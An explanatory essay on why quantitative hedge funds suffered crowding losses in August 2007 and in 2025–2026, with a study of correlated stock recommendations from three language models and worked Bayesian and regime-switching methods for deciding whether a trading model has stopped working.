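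The funds kept their holdings secret, so outsiders have had to reconstruct what happened. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated the daily returns of a simple strategy similar to the ones the funds used. A follow-up with the same main title (Khandani and Lo, 2011) added evidence from individual trades.

### Why the strategy looked safe

Each day, the simulated strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. The further a share's return was from the average, the larger the position. If four shares returned +3%, +1%, −1% and −3%, the strategy, with $100 on each side, would short $75 of the first and $25 of the second, and buy $25 of the third and $75 of the fourth.

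The strategy makes money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse. They often do, because some moves come from investors rushing to trade rather than from news about the company. Managers call this kind of portfolio market-neutral because its two sides offset each other, so a fall in the whole market does little harm. With $100 on each side, if the shares it bought fall by 1.5% and those it shorted fall by 2.5%, the strategy loses $1.50 on the first and gains $2.50 on the second.

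In 2006 the strategy gained an average of 0.15% a day before trading costs, with a standard deviation of 0.52%. It also did well in the previous hedge fund crisis, making money on 18 of the 21 trading days in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse. A reviewer who ran this backtest in July 2007 would have found it reassuring.

Real portfolios looked just as steady. Kane and Enos (2008) report in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* that their own market-neutral portfolio had not lost as much as 0.7% on any of the 676 trading days up to 7 August 2007.

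Shrinking profits were one warning sign. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into similar strategies. Many managers made up the difference with leverage, which is investing with borrowed money. Market-neutral funds measure leverage by adding the value of everything they have bought and shorted, then dividing by their own capital. A fund with $100 million in capital has $100 million bought and $100 million shorted at 2:1. At 8:1 it has $400 million of each, so its gains and losses are four times as large. Khandani and Lo calculate that in 2006 a fund would have needed leverage of about 8:1 to earn what the strategy had earned at 2:1 in 1998.

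### Day by day

The table shows Khandani and Lo's simulated returns and those of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The last column is for a fund that began the week with $100 million and kept $400 million in long positions and $400 million in short positions throughout.

| Day | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 | Capital of the 8:1 fund at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
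| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% | $102.0m |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% | $97.4m |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% | $86.0m |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% | $74.6m |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% | $98.3m |

On Monday a manager who looked at daily returns would have seen a small gain. But when Khandani and Lo simulated a version of the strategy that traded every five minutes, it lost money that day, which suggests that somebody was selling a large portfolio from the market's opening until about 1 pm. They also found signs of a shorter burst of selling on the morning of 1 August. They found these patterns only long afterwards, in a database of about 805 million trades.

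Tuesday's loss was a little over twice the strategy's usual daily swing, which was unpleasant but not alarming. Some funds with other strategies were already in serious trouble. A fund with 8:1 leverage that favoured companies with low share prices relative to their book value would have lost 24% since the morning of 1 August.

By Wednesday's close, the strategy had lost more than five times its usual daily swing while the S&P 500 rose, so ordinary market news could not explain the loss. Kane and Enos lost 4% on Wednesday and another 4% on Thursday.

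Thursday was more confusing because the wider market also fell. The French bank BNP Paribas had stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds with mortgage investments, and central banks were putting cash into the money markets. A manager could reasonably have feared a lasting change in how the market behaved, but a more accurate explanation was already circulating. According to Khandani and Lo, an analyst named Rothman, in a research note first released that day, blamed funds that were cutting their borrowing in a market with too few buyers. A manager who read and believed the note still could not have known when the selling would stop.

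The losses stopped on Friday, when the strategy had its best day of the month. It finished the week down only 0.43% at 2:1 leverage, or 1.72% at 8:1. Kane and Enos wrote the following January that the danger had clearly passed once European markets strengthened on Friday morning, but this was probably much harder to see at the time.

### How the selling spread

Khandani and Lo think the trouble began outside the stock market. American mortgage investments had lost a lot of value in July, and at least one large fund or bank trading desk probably needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk. Mortgage investments were hard to sell, so the fund or desk may have sold a market-neutral share portfolio instead.

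To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. The selling pushes some prices down and the buying pushes others up, so any fund with similar positions loses on both sides. For example, a fund might have $25 million of capital and $100 million on each side. If the shares it owns fall by 1.5% and those it has shorted rise by 1.5%, it loses $3 million, or 12% of its capital. To get back to 8:1 leverage, it has to cut its total positions from $200 million to $176 million. Those $24 million of trades push prices further in the same direction, so other funds lose more and have to cut their positions too.

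The simulated strategy was especially vulnerable because it buys shares that have just fallen. It usually profits when a hurried seller finishes and the price recovers. But a large portfolio can take days to sell, and the shares keep falling in the meantime.

Kane and Enos point out that even modest cuts in positions can cause a crash. If every quantitative fund reduces its positions by 10%, each acts prudently, but together they cause one another severe losses. Khandani and Lo similarly call the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

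Two pieces of evidence support this account. The losses were largest among mid-sized companies, which these funds probably traded most because shares in the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and shares in the largest offer little profit. Over the three days, the strategy lost 8% to 9% in several of the mid-sized groups and 3.5% among the largest companies, but gained 2.5% among the smallest. The fast rebound also suggests that prices had moved because of the selling, not because investors had learned something bad about the companies.

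The trading data also support this. Khandani and Lo ranked companies by five measures common among quantitative funds, such as earnings relative to share price, and tested how well these rankings explained which shares people traded most. On a five-day average, the rankings never explained more than 5% of the variation in trading before July 2007, but they explained more than 10% in early August.

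Trading without moving prices had also become harder. By their estimate, trading $5,000 of a share on 26 July moved its price as much as trading $353,000 had on 2 July. The exact figures depend heavily on the form of their equation, but the change was large. Some of the firms that normally buy from hurried sellers may then have bought less after losing money.

All of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records and cannot tell whether a lender forced the first sale or a few managers chose to reduce their risk. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by 2011 they thought that even those directly involved might not have seen the whole picture.

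### What the models could not see

The simulated strategy uses only past share prices. Other quantitative strategies also use company accounts and earnings. None of these inputs shows how many other funds hold the same positions. This overlap, known as crowding, was probably severe because the funds had studied the same historical data, found many of the same patterns and often used the same commercial software to measure risk.

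Diversifying across strategies did not help much. From January to July 2007, the correlation between Kane and Enos's portfolio and a rough simulation of a three-day version of the buy-the-losers strategy was only 18%. In the first half of August, it rose to 84%. The two strategies normally made money in different ways, but funds were now selling both at once.

A person could have noticed some clues that the models missed. One database showed more than $160 billion in hedge funds that bought and shorted shares at the start of 2007, and shrinking profits suggested fierce competition. These were reasons to doubt the reassuring backtest from 1998, when less money followed such strategies and funds probably borrowed less. The strategy's popularity had since changed the market. But the clues did not show who would sell or when.

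Khandani and Lo show why the losses did not prove that the models' patterns had disappeared, using a thought experiment in which many funds buy shares with odd identification numbers and short those with even numbers. The rule is meaningless, but if one large fund closes its positions, all the others will lose money. Funds with a good rule would lose money in the same way.

The models' estimates of risk are harder to defend. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the bell curve that such statements assume, even one such day would be practically impossible. Khandani and Lo conclude that the assumptions about risk must have been wrong. In particular, the models treated risk as external, when much of it came from the funds' own trades. A reviewer could therefore have been right to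 trust a model's choice of shares but wrong to trust its estimate of how much the fund could safely borrow.

### Cut or hold

By Thursday night, the 8:1 fund in the table had lost about a quarter of its capital. Its leverage had risen to nearly 11:1 because it had less capital to support positions of the same size. Lenders would have been worried. The strategy itself gave no signal to stop and would have tended to increase its positions, because it takes larger positions in shares that have moved further.

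The next table uses the simulated returns to compare what managers could have done. It excludes the cost of selling, which would have been high that week.

| Manager's decision | Capital after Friday's actual rebound | Capital if Friday had been as bad as Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Held everything | $98m | $63m |
| Halved positions on Wednesday night | $92m | $75m |
| Halved positions on Thursday night | $86m | $69m |
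| Sold everything on Wednesday night | $86m | $86m |
| Sold everything on Thursday night | $75m | $75m |

Holding turned out best, but that does not show it was the right decision. After six or seven more days like Thursday, the fund would have lost everything, and its lenders would probably have forced it to sell long before that. Whether to hold depended on how likely a rebound was, and the models' data included no comparable week.

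A fund leveraged 2:1 was down about 6% for the week by Thursday night, and another day like Thursday would have brought the loss to about 9%. Its manager could wait for more information. Khandani and Lo wrote that holding on took "the fortitude (and the credit lines)", and the manager of the 8:1 fund might have been just as confident of a rebound but unable to wait for it.

Investors with spare cash could do even better. In the later simulations, positions opened on 8 and 9 August and held for five days gained 8.2% and 9.0%, before trading costs and without extra leverage. These investors' purchases also helped the other funds by supporting prices.

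Khandani and Lo infer that many of the affected funds cut their positions during the week and so missed part of the rebound. They also quote *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported on 10 August that an important fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7% so far that month, Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund 18%, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund about 20%. These figures predate Friday's rebound and do not show whether the managers had cut or held their positions.

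On 14 August the newspaper reported that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund had lost more than 30% of its value the previous week. The headline referred to a "cash infusion", so Goldman seems to have responded partly by adding money, which few smaller firms could have done.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds have since had slower losses. In a note reported by 鲍 in *动量崩塌、韩股巨震，量化基金面临2025年8月以来最惨回撤！*, Goldman Sachs's trading desk estimated that quantitative funds that buy and short shares lost 3.6% between 22 June and 8 July 2026, their largest fall since August 2025. Kane and Enos had lost more than that in a single day, although some funds may have lost much more than the 2026 average.

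The 2026 losses arose in partly the same way as those of 2007. Goldman blamed sharp shifts between groups of shares and the collapse of momentum trades, which bet that recent winners will keep rising. Momentum trading is nearly the opposite of the strategy Khandani and Lo simulated, but funds can crowd into either one. Most of the losses came from shares the funds had shorted. Funds run by human stock-pickers lost less because they had already reduced their holdings of AI companies, which is some evidence that human judgement helped.

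That advantage may not have lasted. According to a Goldman analysis reported in *Sämsta månaden på 20 år för hedgefonder* (Stenlund, 2026), July 2026 was the worst month for hedge funds relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years. The figure covers hedge funds in general, not only quantitative ones. As AI shares fell, the funds reduced their borrowing and positions at one of the fastest rates in a decade. July was still a small setback in an otherwise strong year for the funds.

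A slower loss gives a reviewer more time to investigate and to sell without moving prices much, but it can be harder to interpret. A loss of 3.6% over two weeks could come from crowding, a model that has stopped working or bad luck, and there may be no sudden rebound to show which.

By 2026 managers had long known that crowding was a risk, and Goldman's note shows that they could get estimates of similar funds' performance within days. Khandani and Lo had advised funds to measure how hard their positions would be to sell and which bets they shared with others, because volatility alone had made the strategies look safe. Kane and Enos had advised managers to make sure they would have enough capital in a crisis.

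Knowing about the danger does not remove it. Kane and Enos expected managers to sell more quickly the next time, which could start a crash sooner. Khandani and Lo add that even if all funds would be safer with less leverage, each can earn more by borrowing heavily while the others hold back. A manager can still reduce their own fund's leverage, but the fund will then earn less in good years, when investors may leave for competitors that borrow more.

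## The AI-stock sell-off of October and November 2026

Investors' crowded positions in AI companies began to unwind in October 2026. Human stock-pickers and quantitative funds lost almost the same amount that month, although people might be expected to cope better than models when a market turns. The sell-off came near the end of a live test of three language models. When all three gave an opinion on a share, they almost always agreed, and their shared opinion was nearly always to buy.

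### From the record high to the rebound

The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted heavily towards technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that hedge funds sold AI shares on five trading days in a row, from 8 to 14 October, cancelling out all their net purchases since the start of 2025. The S&P 500, a broader index, lost 0.87% in October, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*, while one index of large technology companies fell 9%.

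A much sharper fall came on Thursday 5 November, after the Democratic Party's sweep in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the biggest companies in the Composite, fell 6.4% in a day and lost $2.5 trillion in value, and Nvidia fell 9%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the fall to fears that politicians would delay the building of data centres. Investors were also asking whether AI would earn enough to justify the spending on it, and higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money.

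By 11 November, the American market had nearly recovered from the previous week's sell-off, according to Choe's (2026) *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*. In the week to 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 23%, even though the company published strong results that week, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 10%. It was the index's worst week since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

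On Monday 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang. Its shares rose 31.5% that day, their biggest daily gain since 2003, and the Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5%, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Zhang (2026) calculates in *Unanimously Bullish* that Nvidia had lost 47.1% between 7 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq 100 had lost 19.7%. Nvidia's shares needed to rise 89% to recover that loss, so the rebound left them about 30% below their 7 October price.

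The recovery was uneven. Watkins (2026), in *Bull trap?*, reported that the selling of Nvidia resumed the next day. By 1 December, AI shares had risen again and the Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,800, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later it fell 2.4% to 24,187, still about 7% above its close on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links that fall to reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets.

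An election, a resignation and a reinstatement set off some of the largest moves, and a model trained on past prices would have had little basis for predicting any of these events. A person following the news could see why each event mattered, but other investors could too, and they were already trading on the news.

### Selling by rule

Some of the selling required no human judgement. A volatility-control fund holds fewer shares when prices swing more. Suppose a $10 billion fund aims for a volatility of 10% a year. When the volatility of shares is 12.5%, it can keep 80% of its money in them (10 divided by 12.5). If their volatility doubles to 25%, it can keep only 40% in them, so it has to sell $4 billion of shares.

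Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which relays a Bloomberg report from late November, says that quantitative funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October. By comparison, hedge funds sold about $20 billion of technology shares over two weeks in October, according to Goldman. Such sales can reduce the value of other investors' holdings, as happened in August 2007.

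Trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and short what has been falling, were also selling. Goldman's trading desk expected them to sell another $68 billion of shares over five trading days, even though prices had just recovered, because the funds' models did not yet show a lasting improvement. The funds were already short the main American indices, so they would have lost money in the rebound of 23 November.

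Both kinds of fund adapt late to a changing market. The volatility-control fund in the example sells after the swings have grown and buys back only after they have shrunk. If shares rise 6.5% in a day while it holds 40% in them, it gains 2.6%, instead of the 5.2% it would have gained had it not cut its holding. A trend-follower has a similar problem when the Nasdaq 100 moves by 3% to 6% a day and keeps changing direction. A reviewer could override the rule and delay a sale, but the fund would then take more risk than it promised its investors.

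### Funds that gained and funds that lost

Individual funds' results varied widely. The table combines figures from two Hedgeweek articles that relay Bloomberg's reporting, *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* and *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*.

| Fund | October | November | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantedge | +7.2% | −9.4% | +45% |
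| Citadel's Wellington | +1.7% | +0.1% | +15.3% |
| D.E. Shaw's Composite | +0.7% | – | +16% (to October) |
| Millennium | −2.3% | +0.9% | +6.6% |
| Balyasny | −3.4% | +1.5% | −1.2% |
| Value Aligned Research Advisors | −33% | – | – |

Quantedge, which trades by model, gained in October but lost about 3% over October and November combined, so its October gain does not prove that its models handled the sell-off well. The Citadel and D.E. Shaw funds combine many strategies, some run by people and some by models, so their gains do not show which did better.

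Hedgeweek describes Value Aligned as "AI-focused", which seems to refer to what the fund invests in, not to an AI making its decisions. None of these reports gives results for a fund that an AI ran by itself.

Hedge funds that buy and short shares cut risk in the first week of November faster than at any time in more than ten years, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. American funds' net leverage fell by five percentage points in a single trading session, to 42%. Net leverage is the value of what a fund owns minus what it has shorted, as a percentage of its capital. In Asia, human stock-pickers led the selling, while quantitative funds were among those that reduced their short positions.

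The reports do not show whether any manager overrode a model to sell. A manager who sells in a falling market may be following a risk limit, meeting a lender's demand or acting on a hunch, and the totals look the same in each case.

It is also unclear whether the cuts helped. When the market rebounded, funds' net exposure to shares was close to its lowest since before the pandemic, by Goldman's measure. Suppose a manager held $100 million of Nvidia shares on 7 October, which were worth $52.9 million by 20 November. If the manager had sold half that evening, the cash and remaining shares would have been worth $61.2 million after Monday's rise, compared with $69.6 million if the manager had sold nothing. If Nvidia had instead fallen another 20%, the manager would have had $47.6 million after selling half and $42.3 million after selling nothing. On the day of the rebound, Hedgeweek was still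 carrying a warning from JPMorgan's analysts that the sell-off might continue.

### Three models, one opinion

Zhang tested whether a firm could catch one AI's mistakes by asking two others. From 17 February to 24 November 2026, Zhang collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, language models from three companies. The recommendations covered 24 large American-listed companies, mostly in technology. A Buy was right if the share price had risen about 20 trading days later, and a Sell was right if it had fallen. Zhang recorded nearly all the recommendations on the day, which rules out look-ahead bias. Because of a technical failure, Zhang had to produce Claude's recommendations for the last two days afterwards.

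All three models gave a Buy or a Sell on the same share on the same day 189 times. When the Nasdaq 100 had not fallen over the previous 20 trading days, all three chose Buy in 97.0% of these cases. When it had fallen, they did so in 95.6% (65 of 68).

To see how much the second and third models added, Zhang calculated how many independent opinions the three were worth. Let *r* be the average error correlation between pairs of models. If three forecasts have errors of the same typical size σ, the variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + 2*r*)/3. The average of *n* independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

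*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*r*)

| Error correlation | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1 |

Zhang measured an *r* of 0.96, so three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Consulting more models of the same kind would barely help a firm, because the effective number could never exceed 1/*r*, or 1.04.

The effect on a majority vote is easy to check. The models were right 60.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right whenever all three were right or exactly two were:

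0.601³ + 3 × 0.601² × 0.399 = 0.649

The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than a typical single model. Even a moderate correlation between the models' errors would have removed most of the benefit of voting. Under Zhang's model of correlated voters, three forecasters who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but only 60.8% if the correlation is 0.5.

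The figure of 0.96 does not show that the three models reason alike, because most of Zhang's result could come from a shared habit of choosing Buy. If three programs ignored the market and each chose Buy at random 97% of the time, and shares rose in 60% of cases, the programs would usually be right or wrong together. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.88, which by the formula makes them worth 1.09 opinions. Whether or not the models reason alike, three Buys from models that nearly always choose Buy give a reviewer little information about the share in question.

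The three models also disagreed more than these figures suggest. Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 1.8% of Claude's. DeepSeek made 205 Sell calls, but at least one model chose Sell in only six of the 161 cases that Zhang could both score and classify by market conditions. Zhang did not count a Hold as a call, so the comparison left out cases where DeepSeek chose Sell and Claude chose Hold, although a reviewer looking at both answers would have noticed the difference.

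### Was buying after a fall a mistake?

Recommending a share after the market has fallen can be right. In Zhang's data, shares rose over the next 20 trading days 61.9% of the time after a fall and 53.2% of the time otherwise. Unanimous Buys were right more often than these base rates, 69.0% of the time after a fall and 61.9% otherwise. But there were only 58 scored cases after a fall, so the advantage there is about four extra correct calls. Many of the 20-day periods overlap, and the companies' shares tended to move more than the market, which would have helped Buy calls while prices were rising.

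The result after a fall is also weaker evidence about the autumn sell-off than it seems. Zhang could score only calls made by about late October, because later ones had not yet run for 20 trading days. Most of the falling-market data behind the 61.9% base rate must therefore come from earlier dips in 2026, after which buying often paid off. A model or person that had learned from those dips would have been poorly prepared for October.

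DeepSeek's Sell calls may have contained a useful warning about the market. When they made up a larger proportion of its calls, the Nasdaq 100 tended to do worse over the following 20 trading days. The link was only just statistically significant, rested on about four calls a day, and was one of six that Zhang tested. The Sell calls were a weaker guide to individual shares. Zhang also ran a trading rule that sold a holding when DeepSeek chose Sell, and 58.5% of the shares it sold then fell, compared with 51.4% of shares picked at random on the same days. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

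A limit on the size of each holding had a clearer effect. Zhang simulated buying $500,000 of a share every time Claude chose Buy and never selling. The purchases totalled $544 million and lost $64 million, or 11.7% of the total. Allowing no more than five purchases of any one share cut the spending to $54.5 million and the loss to $0.4 million, or 0.8%. The limit improved the results for all five sources of calls Zhang tested it on. It did not improve the choices themselves, and every version still lost money in the period after 26 July, which included the sell-off. But a reviewer can apply such a limit without knowing whether the model is right.

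All of this comes from one author's trading system. Zhang chose the 24 companies and added some of them along the way. The companies are large, successful firms in closely related businesses, so their prices often move together. The data cover only one major sell-off. Models asked about a broader range of companies, or asked to argue against a purchase, might disagree more often.

### Whether people adapted better

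The 833 calls that Zhang made by hand allow a small comparison between a person and the models. All but three were Buys, and they were right 56.2% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek's (56.0%) and slightly more often than Claude's (54.0%) or Gemini's (53.6%). A reviewer who leaned as strongly toward Buys would have approved nearly everything Claude recommended.

Some evidence from before the sell-off favours Zhang. Zhang's calls whose 20 days ended by 30 September earned 4.0% per 20 days, after Zhang adjusted the returns for the market and for leanings such as a preference for recent winners. The plausible range was 1.4% to 6.6%, and no other source had a clearly positive result. Over the whole period, adjusted for the market alone, the figure was 1.3%, and the true value could easily be zero. The two calculations differ in method as well as dates, so the sell-off may not explain all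 of the drop.

Economists have a reason to expect people to do better than models in a downturn. In *Man vs. Machine: Quantitative and Discretionary Equity Management*, Simona Abis uses prospectuses to identify which American mutual funds rely on models and which rely on a manager's judgement, then compares the two groups. Abis argues that quantitative funds can process more information but adapt less easily when conditions change. Consistent with this, they hold shares in more companies, concentrate on picking shares and end up in more crowded trades, while human managers switch between picking shares and timing the market as the economy changes.

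The results for October 2026 do not show such an advantage. According to Goldman's figures, hedge funds run by human stock-pickers lost 3.5% and quantitative ones lost 3.6%. Goldman has tracked both groups since 2016, and October was the first month in which both lost more than 3%. When the quantitative funds slumped in June and July, the human stock-pickers lost less.

October is a weak test of Abis's theory because it was a single month in which the S&P 500 hardly fell, not a recession, and because hedge funds can borrow and short shares far more freely than mutual funds. Managers' returns also varied widely around the averages. Institutional Investor, using data from the research firm PivotalPath, reports a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the top and bottom managers in one broad group of share funds, and 3.7 points among market-neutral funds. Both gaps are many times larger than the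 0.1 points between Goldman's two groups, so an investor's choice of manager mattered far more that month than the choice between people and models.

The two groups may have done equally badly because they owned many of the same shares. Institutional Investor attributes both groups' losses to crowded AI positions, a reversal in momentum trades and managers cutting risk. A person reviewing a model's trades offers little protection against crowding if they would have bought the same shares.

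## Deciding whether a model still fits the market

A fund that lost money in October 2026 had to judge whether its model had stopped working or just had a bad month. A reviewer can use Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence should change a probability, to make this judgment. An invented example shows the steps and how much the answer depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

Suppose a trading model normally gains an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the patterns it relies on have failed, the reviewer expects it to lose an average of 0.5% a day, with a standard deviation of 1.5%. Yesterday the reviewer thought there was a 1% chance that the patterns had failed. Today the model lost 2%.

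### What one bad day shows

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds:

odds of failure after the loss = odds before × (likelihood of the loss if the model has failed ÷ likelihood if it still works)

A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. To find the two likelihoods, the reviewer has to assume a shape for the returns, usually the normal distribution, or bell curve. A 2% loss is then one standard deviation below a failed model's average, but 4.1 standard deviations below a working model's. The likelihoods are the heights of the two curves at −2%, which are 0.161 for a failed model and 0.000179 for a working one. The loss is about 900 times as likely if the model has failed, so the odds of failure rise from 0.0101 to about 9.1, which is a probability of 9.1/10.1, or 90%.

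Now suppose that a working model's returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This curve also has a single hump, but it has fatter tails, meaning that extreme days are more common. (The fewer the degrees of freedom, the fatter the tails.) Its height at a return *x* is:

(0.368 / *s*) × [1 + (*x* − 0.05)² / (3*s*²)]⁻²

Setting *s* to 0.5/√3, or 0.289, keeps the standard deviation at 0.5%. The height at −2% is then 0.00401. The loss is only 40 times as likely if the model has failed as if it still works, so the odds of failure rise to 0.41, a probability of 29%.

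Out of a million days like today, the reviewer expects the model to have failed on 10,000 and to be working on 990,000. The table shows how many days of each kind would bring a loss between 1.95% and 2.05%.

| Assumed shape of a working model's returns | Days with this loss, failed model | Days with this loss, working model | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 161 | 18 | 90% |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 161 | 397 | 29% |

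### Why the assumption about rare events matters

Under the normal distribution, a working model would lose 2% or more about once in 190 years, so almost any other explanation for such a loss looks more plausible. Under the Student t, one that large would happen about once every 350 trading days. Both distributions have the same standard deviation, so a reviewer who knows only that figure cannot tell which frequency is right.

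The fatter tails are closer to how markets behave. Das (2026), in *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets*, fitted Student t distributions to the daily returns of 13 stock indices, with data from as early as 1990. The best fits had between 2.4 and 4.0 degrees of freedom, with 2.8 for the S&P 500. *Great year, bad Sharpe?* (2023) finds that a t distribution with four degrees of freedom fits the returns of 1,608 exchange-traded funds well and that a normal distribution does not. Using four degrees of freedom in the example hardly changes the answer. But according to *Financial Return Distributions* (2021), such tails are not universal, and these studies looked at indices and funds, not the returns of one firm's trading model.

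The model's own history may not show whether it still fits the market. Even if the Student t is right, there is about a 49% chance that a year of returns will contain no loss of 2% or more. Kane and Enos's long run without a large daily loss was no warning of the losses of August 2007.

The example is also flawed because it assumes fat tails only for the working model. It implies that the model is almost certainly working after an 8% loss, since such a loss is nearly impossible under the failed model's bell curve. If the failed model's returns also follow a Student t with three degrees of freedom, the 2% loss implies a 21% chance of failure, and no single day's loss can raise that chance above 27%. On those assumptions, a reviewer needs more than one day's return to be confident that the model has failed.

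The starting probability also matters. With the Student t used only for the working model, a prior of 0.1% gives a 4% chance of failure after the loss, and a prior of 5% gives 68%. If failures last five days on average, the 1% prior means expecting one about every two years. Few firms have run a model long enough to know whether that rate is about right.

### Whether to cut the position

With a 29% chance of failure, the model probably still works. But a failed model loses ten times as much per day as a working one gains, so the reviewer should not wait until failure is more likely than not. If *p* is the probability of failure, the average daily return from holding is:

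0.05% × (1 − *p*) − 0.5% × *p* = 0.05% − 0.55% × *p*

This is negative once *p* exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. At 29%, holding loses an average of 0.11% a day, so if trading cost nothing, the reviewer should close the position.

Suppose, though, that selling the positions and later buying them back costs 0.3% in total. Cutting now is worthwhile only if the reviewer avoids enough bad days to cover that cost. The next table assumes the reviewer stays out for as long as a failure would last.

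| Length of a failure | Average loss avoided if the probability is 29% | Probability above which cutting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.11% | 64% |
| 2 days | 0.22% | 36% |
| 5 days | 0.54% | 20% |
| 10 days | 1.09% | 15% |

At 29%, cutting is worth its cost if a failure would last five days but not if it would last two. A reviewer who assumed a normal distribution and got 90% would cut even for a one-day failure. So the choice of distribution, which may be a default setting in the firm's risk software, could determine whether the fund sells.

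If a failure always has the same chance *c* of continuing from one day to the next, it lasts 1/(1 − *c*) days on average. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) applies this standard result to simulated data that switch between two hidden states. A 50% chance of continuing gives an average of two days, and an 80% chance gives five. The reviewer would need many past failures to tell 50% from 80%.

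### Rebounds and partial cuts

Holding looks better if losses tend to reverse, as most of them did in August 2007. Suppose a five-day failure has an even chance of ending with a 2% gain on the sixth day, which a reviewer who has sold will miss. At a 29% probability of failure, the possible rebound is worth 0.29% (29% × 50% × 2%), which reduces the average loss from holding from 0.54% to about 0.26%. That is slightly less than the 0.3% cost of cutting, so the reviewer should hold.

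The chance of a rebound is hard to estimate. Losses from forced selling are more likely to reverse than losses from a lasting change in how companies earn money, but the two can look the same on the day. A reviewer who remembers one famous rebound may also overestimate the chance of another.

When the cost of trading rises in proportion to the amount sold, a partial cut never gives the best average result. Selling half then gives exactly the average of selling everything and selling nothing, so one of those must be at least as good. But large sales usually move prices against the seller. If selling half as much moves the price half as far, the total cost is only a quarter as large. For a $100 million portfolio, a 29% chance of failure and a two-day failure, the results are:

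| Share of the portfolio sold | Average loss avoided | Cost of trading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Half | $109,000 | $75,000 | +$34,000 |
| All | $218,000 | $300,000 | −$82,000 |

Selling half is the best of the three. If the failure lasted five days, selling everything would be better, with a net gain of $244,000 compared with $197,000 from selling half.

A partial cut can also keep a fund in business. If the model has failed and the reviewer keeps the whole position for five days, the fund has about a one in twenty chance of losing 8% or more, on top of the 2% already lost. The manager of a heavily leveraged fund could reasonably accept a somewhat lower average return to halve the worst losses.

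### Models that look for regime changes

A reviewer can use a statistical model to detect shifts instead of repeating these calculations by hand every day. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) developed a method for inferring unobserved shifts in growth and applied it to the American economy. Hamilton found that shifts from growth to contraction recurred as part of the business cycle, and suggested using them to date recessions objectively. Economists have since applied such regime-switching models to share prices and interest rates.

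*Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005), a later introduction to the method, sets out the calculation. Each period starts with the previous period's probabilities, adjusted for the chance that the regime has changed since. Bayes' rule then updates them with the new observation. In the example, suppose a failed model has an 80% chance of still being failed the next day, and a working one has a 0.2% chance of failing overnight. After the 2% loss, the 29% probability of failure drops to 23% by the next morning, because the failure may already have ended. It then rises to 64% if the model loses another 1%, or falls to 8% if the model gains 0.3%.

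Hamilton argues that it is usually wise to allow for a return to the old regime, since financial crises end and governments reverse their policies. A reviewer who treats every change as permanent will be slow to resume using a good model.

These models take time to detect a change, because a few bad days can also occur by chance. A common shortcut is to average the most recent returns and see which regime's mean is closer. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching*, analyse how many days to include. A longer window averages out more noise but is more likely to contain returns from before a switch. For two regimes, they prove that when a switch falls inside the window, this method picks the wrong regime exactly half the time, averaged over the switch's position and direction. With a 20-day window in the example, it would typically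 take ten bad days for the average to move closer to the failed regime's mean, so a five-day failure would usually be over before the method detected it.

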